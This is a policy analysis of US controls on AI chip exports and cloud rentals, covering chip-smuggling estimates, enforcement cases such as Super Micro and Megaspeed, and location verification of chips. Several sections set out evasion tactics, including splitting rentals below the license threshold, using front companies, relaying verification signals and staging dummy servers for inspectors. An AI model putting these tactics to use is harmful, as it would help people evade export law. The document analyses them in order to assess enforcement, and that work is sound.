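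The checks cover more companies than the license requirement clearly does. The data center should identify a Chinese fund with 10 percent of the Singapore company as an indirect owner, but the fund is hardly an ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that "parent" has a broad meaning under the rule. A cautious data center may turn away customers with such owners.

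The data center may also have to ask about its customers' customers. According to the preamble, the rule applies when a company from outside the D:5 countries rents the chips and uses them to train models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one. A supplier renting 1,000 H200s in Japan to a French AI developer would not normally need a license, but it might if the developer then licensed a model to a Chinese carmaker. The rule's wording could cover almost any foreign developer with a paying customer in China, which seems broader than necessary to stop Chinese companies from training models abroad.

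### Chips that are already installed

Millions of advanced chips were already in foreign data centers when the rule took effect. BIS claims authority over them because the EAR covers in-country transfers, which include a change in how someone uses an item, even if the item doesn't move. Suppose a data center operator bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 for Australian customers, loses those customers in 2027 and wants to offer 1,000 of the chips to Tencent. Under the new rule, the operator must first get a license, even if another company imported the chips.

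Suppliers that ship chips without a license must warn the recipient that it will need BIS's permission if it later provides computing above the threshold to D:5 companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The warning makes it harder for an operator in Johor Bahru to claim ignorance of American law.

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to D:5 companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they will "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it may be reasonable to assume the same 12 million TPP. Applying by the deadline is not enough, and Nvidia said the review of its H200 licenses took more than six months. At that pace, even an operator that applied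 on the first day would miss the deadline.

An operator that keeps serving the same customers with the same chips has transferred nothing and changed no use, so it is not obvious what law it breaks. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift. The threat of future restrictions makes more sense as a commercial threat. An operator that cannot buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will lose its other customers too, but the threat is much weaker against one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

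### Licenses for five countries

The end-use rule does not apply if the supplier does not know, and had no good reason to suspect, who will rent the chips. BIS has added a requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that does not depend on what the supplier knows. Sending covered chips to these countries, or moving them within one, generally requires a license whatever their use. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider the effect on US security, how well the country enforces its own export controls and how far it cooperates with American investigators.

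A broad exception covers recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Their suppliers must report each month who received the chips, who owns the recipient, where the chips went, how many there were and their TPP, according to the National Law Review. A Malaysian telephone company that wants 16 H100s needs a license, but Microsoft could receive 16,000 at a nearby data center if the supplier files its reports. That gives American cloud companies a large advantage over local ones. Presumably the reason is that the US government can punish Microsoft more easily than a company with no business in America.

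The exception covers only the requirement for these five countries. Microsoft's supplier would still need a license if it knew the data center would provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Before the rule came out, The Information reported that BIS would exempt American-run data centers that blocked users in China. The published version has no such exemption from the end-use rule, though a data center that actually blocks them should never reach the threshold.

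The Information had also expected Norway and South Africa to be on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries later, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. These threats may matter more to Malaysia than the licenses do. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

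### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows from billing the name on the account, the type and number of chips, and the hours used. It can use the chip and hour figures to calculate an upper limit on the computation performed. For example, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days can perform at most about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The provider can also often tell training from inference by measuring electricity use and network traffic. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy in step, exchanging data mainly with one another, while inference tends to rise and fall with the time of day as users send requests from outside.

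It is much harder to tell what the model is for. A customer that rents whole machines usually controls all the software on them. On shared machines, the provider might be able to read the memory, but contracts often forbid this and customers may encrypt their files. Nvidia's H100 and later data-center chips also offer a confidential mode that prevents the machine's owner from reading the data being processed. A provider sees far more if it sells access to a finished model, because the questions and answers then pass through its own software.

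Resellers even hide who is using the chips. If a data center rents 3,000 chips to a broker in Singapore, its records list only the broker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the chips, and that existing contracts may not entitle operators to ask.

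These limits matter most for the rule's exemption of "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos on TikTok or products in an online shop. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same national security threat. A data center can supply them with any amount of computing power if the supplier files a report and the chips do nothing else. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

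ByteDance could have a legitimate need for tens of thousands of chips to rank videos, but it also develops chatbots, and it can switch an H100 from one job to the other with a software command. A provider might notice a change in network traffic, but it might also mistake training a new ranking system for training a chatbot, since both keep many chips busy for a long time. Unless BIS or the provider can inspect the software, the exemption depends heavily on ByteDance reporting its use honestly.

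### Ways around the threshold

A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. Each contract would come to 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold, and the developer would have 7,500 chips in all. An operator could not stay under the threshold by dividing one large order among its own connected buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the buildings can be in different countries.

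The ten companies in the example have no such link unless the customer creates one. The customer does not need one for inference, because each data center can run its own copies of the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single H100. Splitting the work would also work well for the many smaller experiments that developers run before a large training run.

Training one large model across ten sites is harder because data moves more slowly between data centers than within a server. Chips inside a server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second, 72 times the 12.5 gigabytes a second that a 100-gigabit line between two data centers carries. Methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo reduce the problem by letting each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing results. If the developer joined the sites this way, BIS could argue that they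 had become linked. But each provider would still see only its own 750 chips, and a supplier that did not know about the others would not need a license. To detect the link, someone would have to compare the customer lists of all ten companies, which the rule does not require them to send to BIS.

A developer could also hide its ownership by renting through a Singapore company with a local director and local shareholders on paper. Even accurate ownership records may not show a close relationship, because a lender need not appear as an owner. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. A company could also move its headquarters out of China, and BIS would then have to decide whether the move was real.

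Companies can use the largest gap without deceiving anyone. Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. As the National Law Review points out, chips installed in the United States stay there, so the section does not cover computing power rented from an American data center. Alibaba could apparently rent 10,000 B200s in Texas without a license under this rule, although its provider in Osaka would need a license for 334.

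A rule meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models should apply equally to chips in the United States and chips abroad. There is some reason to treat them differently, since American courts and agencies can demand records from a data center in Texas, or order it to cut off a customer, much more easily than they can in Malaysia. But this only helps if someone is monitoring what customers do. A developer could train a model in Texas and download the weights, and it would still have the model after losing access to the chips.

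The rule can slow down large Chinese developers even if it cannot stop them. Ten contracts take longer to negotiate than one, small clusters are less convenient, and a provider that suspects its customer of evasion may withdraw. The rule will probably be most effective at preventing the largest and most visible deals, in which a data center operator installs thousands of chips for a single Chinese company.

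### What it costs everyone else

Most customers of foreign data centers have nothing to do with China, but the operators have to check them anyway. A Japanese university that rents a few dozen H100s may have to document who controls it, because the data center has to satisfy its supplier to get its next delivery. Katten notes that operators, suppliers and lenders may have to review their business, even in countries allied with the United States. A bank that has financed a data center on the basis of a contract with Tencent now has to consider whether BIS will let the contract continue.

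The expense falls unevenly. A large American cloud company already has staff who screen customers, and it can spread the cost over millions of accounts. A small Thai operator has to set up the same checks and get a license for its chips, and it may lose the Chinese customers it was built to serve. A Chinese company whose use is harmless but not covered by the recommender exemption, such as testing car designs, will have to wait for a license or rent less computing power.

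The first market reports suggest that some operators have lost business. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks rental prices, said that data centers in Asia were trying to sell computing power they had expected Chinese companies to use. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. However, prices had already started to fall during October, and the November price was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier. If the operators find buyers in the United States, their losses may be brief and American developers will benefit.

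Chinese companies also had some warning. Before the rule came out, a major Chinese cloud provider discussed reserving overseas Nvidia chips, and other companies contacted data centers about doing the same, according to The Business Times. The value of any reservations depends on how BIS handles the 90-day licenses.

### Did BIS already have this power?

BIS describes the new end-use control as "a logical extension of existing controls". In the preamble, BIS also asserts that an older control already covered many of these rentals. Since November 17, 2023, companies have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, and chips in a data center where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power.

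The older control and the new one can give opposite results. If a data center has 200 H100s and rents 120 to a Chinese company, the older control applies on BIS's reading, because the company uses 60 percent of the chips. The new one does not, because the combined performance of 120 H100s is far below 12 million TPP. If the data center has 10,000 H100s and rents 4,000 to the company, the new control applies but the older one does not.

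BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Suppose a supplier sent 10,000 H100s to Malaysia in 2024 for a data center that ByteDance was going to fill. Its lawyers may well have told it that the shipment was legal. It must now either report a violation it does not believe it committed or say nothing and hope BIS does not ask about it. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review treats the new reading of the rule as retroactive.

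BIS can argue that, in ordinary English, a data center built to ByteDance's order is built "for" ByteDance, even if another company owns it. But it is hard to get a 50 percent threshold from the phrase "for an entity", and the agency's conduct suggests that it didn't read the rule this way at the time. It had told the industry that computing capacity was outside the EAR, and in the 2023 rule it asked the public how it might deal with Chinese companies that rented computing power. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is truly ambiguous, and they are reluctant to defer to a reading that takes people by surprise. A company prosecuted for a 2024 shipment would have a good defense, at least if the data center wasn't built specifically for a Chinese customer.

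BIS has a stronger legal case for controlling new shipments, because ECRA lets the agency control exports by end use. If BIS can bar a supplier from shipping chips for a Chinese missile program, it can also bar shipping them for a cluster rented to a Chinese company. Its authority becomes less certain the further a rule reaches beyond the shipment itself. When an operator replaces an Australian customer with Tencent, BIS calls that a change in end use, but the operator could argue that it is still renting out the chips as before.

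The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not acted. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently believing it needed a new law to regulate such access. Opponents of the November rule can cite that support as evidence that the agency knew its powers were limited. BIS could reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

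The act could also let BIS regulate rentals inside the United States, because the agency's power would no longer depend on a chip being exported. The defense bill's language on overseas data centers could give BIS some of the authority that the act would. Each bill will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first, and neither would clarify whether a supplier broke the law in 2024.

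## How many chips are smuggled, and can they be traced?

A Chinese company that can't get a license, or can't rent enough computing power abroad, can buy smuggled chips. By the end of 2025 smugglers had probably brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide because nearly all the evidence comes from cases that somebody happened to discover.

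### How chips leave the legal supply chain

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go through server builders such as Dell, Super Micro and Gigabyte, and may then pass through a distributor and a reseller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes only a few major distributors but a diffuse network of small resellers worldwide. A smuggler needs only one seller to accept a false story about who the buyer is.

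Typically, a company in a third country such as Malaysia or Singapore orders the servers and signs papers naming itself as the end user. It may be a shell company or a real cloud provider that keeps some of the chips. Someone then sends the servers on to China, often under a false description. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" of the plan, a term the EAR defines broadly. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so dealers in China can advertise openly. According to Epoch AI, they may charge one and a half to two times the original price.

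The first conviction for diverting AI chips involved a small company near Houston. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to a scheme involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). But agents stopped about $100 million worth from leaving the country. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that the plea deal indicates reached China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $53 million, a third of the $160 million.

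### Estimating the total

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 by extrapolating from known cases. Its median estimate is 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In the model, shell companies buy small batches from resellers, while front companies posing as cloud providers place large orders and send part of them to China. CNAS chose plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, then had a computer draw random values from those ranges many times. One draw might have three fronts sending 2,000 chips each, and another might have ten sending 5,000 each. The median and range summarize the results of all the draws.

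CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers could be advertising the same chips, or chips they have not yet obtained.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Its median assumption is that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of all smuggling. If every allegation were true and every chip had reached China, the total would be 282,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.1 million. But courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the allegations heavily and gets a median of 530,000.

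The estimated total depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators find, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI's guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, ranges from 10 to 80 percent. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the real total is a million at a 10 percent detection rate and 125,000 at 80 percent.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8 million, so the estimate depends on how often the model samples a very large dealer. The median for both years together is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

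The combined range is narrower than either of the two estimates behind it because averaging a random draw from each tends to cancel out their errors. That works only if the errors are unrelated, but both sets of evidence include some of the same smugglers and rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If a broker exaggerated to a reporter, both estimates went up. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval.

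The medians of 140,000 and 660,000 look far apart mainly because they measure different things. CNAS counted chips in one year, while Epoch AI's figure is for computing power and runs to the end of 2025. A single B200 counts as more than two H100s. Epoch AI also published a like-for-like comparison, using an analyst's projection for the newsletter ChinaTalk to extend the CNAS figures to 2025:

| Median estimate | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
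|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The gap is wider for computing power because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer chips, with Blackwells making up about half of the 2025 total. The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's projection started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS, so all three could be wrong in the same direction.

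### What trade and purchasing records show

Customs statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on what smugglers tell reporters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Widespread smuggling could produce a gap in this direction, because smugglers have more reason to lie to customs officers in Malaysia than in China. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, or between a fifth and just over a quarter of its median estimate.

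But countries' records of the same trade often differ for reasons other than smuggling. If a Malaysian factory builds a server and ships it through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Many servers also contain no AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions instead. In Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, usually as part of much larger contracts. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, those shipments would amount to about 450 chips.

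These numbers are far smaller than the other estimates because C4ADS counted only chips that a document mentions explicitly. It calls its findings an almost certain undercount. The findings are good evidence that smuggling happens and that some buyers have links to China's defense industry, but they can't be scaled up to a national total. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that some of the expensive shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and that C4ADS gets most of its funding from the US government.

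The technology news site The Information made a much larger allegation, reporting that one network had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. That is more chips than in all the diversion cases in Epoch AI's database combined. Reuters could not verify the allegation, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

Seizures catch only a small share of smuggled chips. Malaysian customs officers stopped 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026 and 72 in June, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common number, the two seizures totaled about 800. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about that many chips into China a day in 2025.

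### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The defendants are co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan-based sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. According to the indictment, the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that could not have stored or used so many, and brokers sent most of them on to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the arrests of Liaw and Sun and described Chang as a fugitive.

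Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for November 2. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men. Investigators believe that many of the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

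It is less clear how many servers reached China. The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth, but the indictment specifically traces $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes the real figure is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. At its conversion rate, $510 million is about 29,000 H100-equivalents and $2.5 billion is about 141,000.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the data center company in Singapore, may have been involved in diversion on a similar scale, but the evidence is weaker. The company, a spinoff from a Chinese gaming business, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They might be in China, or they might have been in a warehouse or on their way to a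 legitimate buyer. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

The cases involving Megaspeed and Super Micro account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of alleged diversion. If the Megaspeed case turned out not to involve diversion, that total would fall by about two-fifths.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the two departments announced no charges when they published this timeline on November 16, 2026.

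Megaspeed denies breaking any law. Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They did warn her for playing down her role in the company and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, its first additions in more than a year. That was 17 months after Nvidia had cut the company off. In the meantime, a seller who checked the list would not have found Megaspeed on it. An earlier listing would not have alerted Megaspeed to the investigation, which it had known about since the agents' visit. BIS also didn't need to prove smuggling first. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre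 of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of diversion, which it could presumably have done a year earlier.

BIS acted after reports of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had drawn attention to the delay. US intelligence suspected her of working for China, which China denies. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him on the day of the listing, after President Trump intervened. The important question for enforcement is whether Nvidia influenced the government's investigation of its customer, and Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee export compliance.

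Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, thinks the listing has a gap because BIS left out a footnote it has used for other companies to cover foreign-made goods, which include most of Nvidia's chips. BIS answers that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is illegal wherever the chip was made. BIS seems to be right, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers such chips worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The missing footnote could still matter for weaker foreign-made chips. A bigger limitation is that the list identifies companies by name, and anyone can register a new one.

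### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Investigators can trace a smuggled chip by its serial number, but only after they find it. When a rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte identified it as a sample unit it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had obtained the export permits and a signed promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. Gigabyte's records show who bought the rack but not how it got to Shanghai.

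Location verification is meant to show where a chip is while it is running. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that identifies it. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. The number is new each time, so a smuggler can't reuse an old reply.

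Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers a millisecond. They have to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance. Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that is supposed to be in Johor Bahru, just across the border in Malaysia, and gets a reply in 3 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 300 kilometers away by cable. China's nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China. (Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than light in fiber, so a cautious verifier would allow 450 kilometers, which is still nowhere near Hainan.)

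If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be 3,000 kilometers away, or it could be in Johor Bahru on a slow network. Timing can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate.

The verifier also has to accept some slow replies, or it would keep accusing honest owners. Smugglers can take advantage of this by forwarding the landmark's messages to a chip somewhere else. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, give a formula for how far away the chip could be:

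*Hidden distance = signal speed × (longest accepted time − fastest honest time) ÷ 2*

If honest replies take at least 2 milliseconds and the verifier accepts anything up to 12, a chip could be up to 1,000 kilometers (200 × 10 ÷ 2) from its registered location. That would be harmless for a chip registered in Johor Bahru, but one registered in Hanoi could be in southern China.

Much of the variation in reply times comes from the computer around the chip and the public internet. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a mobile-phone radio into the chip's package, so that messages to the chip bypass both. In their simulations, this cut the spread of reply times from chips at their declared location to 2.6 milliseconds, so a chip could still be moved about 260 kilometers without detection. The design would need new hardware and a private mobile network at every data center.

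Their design would also stop a chip from computing when it failed a check, until it passed another, so false alarms would interrupt legitimate work. They set the time limit so that an honest chip fails one check in a thousand. With 100,000 chips checked every hour, that would be 2,400 failures a day. The verifier would suspect smuggling only after a chip had nine failures in a thousand checks.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. If Alibaba rented a chip in Johor Bahru, the chip would pass every time. The check also doesn't work while a chip is switched off, for example in a warehouse or on a ship, which is when smugglers move it. A chip that stops replying may be in China, or it may be broken.

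### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia is developing its own version, software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald report that it will come first to Blackwell chips, as part of a service for managing large numbers of chips. Data center operators choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler wouldn't install it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator could also switch it off. The software would be more useful if BIS made it a condition of export, because a chip that never reported its location would then stand out.

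The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-verification mechanism in advanced AI chips for export. The mechanism could use any techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

Cost is a weak objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to write the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 460 H200s. An early version has already worked on H100s, so some existing chips could probably use it after an update.

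Nvidia raised a more serious objection in August 2025, when it argued that putting backdoors or remote off switches into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20. Signing a random number doesn't require access to a customer's data, and a location check doesn't need an off switch. But the design by Rajaraman and colleagues includes an off switch, and a foreign government would have good reason to worry about a chip that stops working without authorization from an American server. Congress could address much of this concern by requiring the location check and forbidding remote shutdown.

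Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia also argues smuggled servers don't last long because they get no official support or software updates. This may put off some buyers, but others evidently pay well above the normal price for the same hardware. Jacobs adds that industry leaders doubt tracking would stop the trade. They are probably right, but a check can still be worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive, as Avellar and Grunewald argue.

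### Inspections and how to cheat them

An inspector can visit a data center to look for the chips, but can be deceived. According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 for a Commerce Department officer who had come to see equipment that was already in China. The dummies carried the real servers' serial-number labels. An inspector can guard against this by asking the operator to turn on a few machines and have each chip sign a random number with a key stored inside it, which is harder to transfer than a label.

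Inspectors can test a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data center should have 10,000 chips and the owner has sold 1,000 of them. The chance that 50 randomly chosen chips are all still there is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so the inspector would almost certainly discover that chips are missing. If the owner has sold only 100, the chance that all 50 are still there rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding one missing.

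Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper approach, in which BIS would name particular chips and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner who had moved chips from Malaysia to Shenzhen would struggle to get them back in time. The extra work should be manageable, since data centers already remove chips for repair. In one study of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. Video inspections would be cheaper still, but an operator could fake them with AI.

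All of these methods require a list of where each chip should be, and BIS doesn't have a complete one. License applications and export filings show what companies shipped, not whether the chips are still where they were sent. CNAS proposed making companies notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. The monthly reports on shipments to American-owned data centers in Southeast Asia and Brazil, required since November 2026, provide a small part of this information, but they mainly cover the owners BIS already trusts most.

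### Can BIS enforce the rules?

BIS had a budget of $191 million when CNAS published its estimate in June 2025, and spent about $55 million on export enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three cases. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on new controls against Russia and China. The Trump administration asked for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger sum would not fully close the gap, and they describe the bureau's technology as outdated.

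The government has still become more active. In their November statement, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, not including Megaspeed, and reported that penalties across all export cases had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. In October prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California business, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Without knowing the detection rate, nobody can tell whether the additional cases mean that BIS is catching a larger share of smugglers or that there is more smuggling.

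Avellar and Grunewald recommend that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checks, though no such system exists yet. An auditor paid by the company it inspects might go easy on it, so BIS would have to repeat some of the checks itself.

CNAS also recommends rewarding whistleblowers. Staging a warehouse full of dummy servers takes many people, and any of them could report it. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects with their help. On the same terms, a $200 million penalty for chip smuggling would earn an informant $20 million to $60 million, probably far more than a smuggler would pay a warehouse worker to keep quiet.

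## What happens when the controlled item is a file that can be copied?

US export law can treat a file containing a model's weights as "technology", a category that also includes blueprints and manuals, and can require a license to export it, as it does for servers. But most of what makes the requirement enforceable for servers is missing for a file. An inspector who counts chips can discover that some are gone, whereas someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, and its owner may never learn that a copy exists.

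### A shipment and a file

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line carrying 10 billion bits a second moves a file that size in about 13 minutes. The table compares the file with the 1,000 H200s from earlier examples.

| | 1,000 H200 chips | Weights of one large model |
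|---|---|---|
| Size | 125 eight-chip servers, about 16 metric tons | 1 terabyte, on a drive smaller than a phone |
| Time to move abroad | Days, by air freight | 13 minutes |
| Customs declaration | Yes | No |
| What the sender has left | Nothing | The original |
| Total after ten rounds of passing it on | 1,000 chips | 1,024 copies |

The last row assumes that everyone who has the file sends it to one new person in each round. Ten rounds would take a little over two hours. The Chinese engineers reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, and they could have brought 80 models of this size home in the same luggage.

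A chip control can fail often and still be useful. If smugglers bring in a tenth of the chips that Chinese companies want, those companies get a tenth of the computing power. But a single leaked copy of a model's weights gives them the whole model. The leak can't be reversed either, because, as Barnett points out, a government that promised to delete the weights could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

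Running a copied model still requires hardware. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold a one-terabyte model, so the 1,000 chips in the table could run 125 copies at once. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people a copied model serves, but they can hardly stop a government or a criminal group from running it.

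### The control on closed weights

The Biden administration tried to control weights anyway. Alongside chip quotas, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. It covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the file to themselves, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more (Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) summarizes the rule plainly). Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need almost ten months to perform that many operations. In the preamble, the bureau worried that such models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks.

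Sending these weights anywhere abroad required a license or an exception. Companies from the United States and the 18 close allies could receive them in most countries if they stored the weights securely. Everyone else faced a presumption of denial. This made the rule stricter about weights than about chips. A Polish company could have shared in Poland's chip quota but would probably not have got a copy of a leading closed model, though it could still have used the model over the internet. The conditions for approved data centers expressly allowed them to offer this access.

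BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on controlled chips. A French company that trained a model in France on Nvidia hardware would have needed an American license to send the weights to India, and so would a company that had only fine-tuned somebody else's controlled model.

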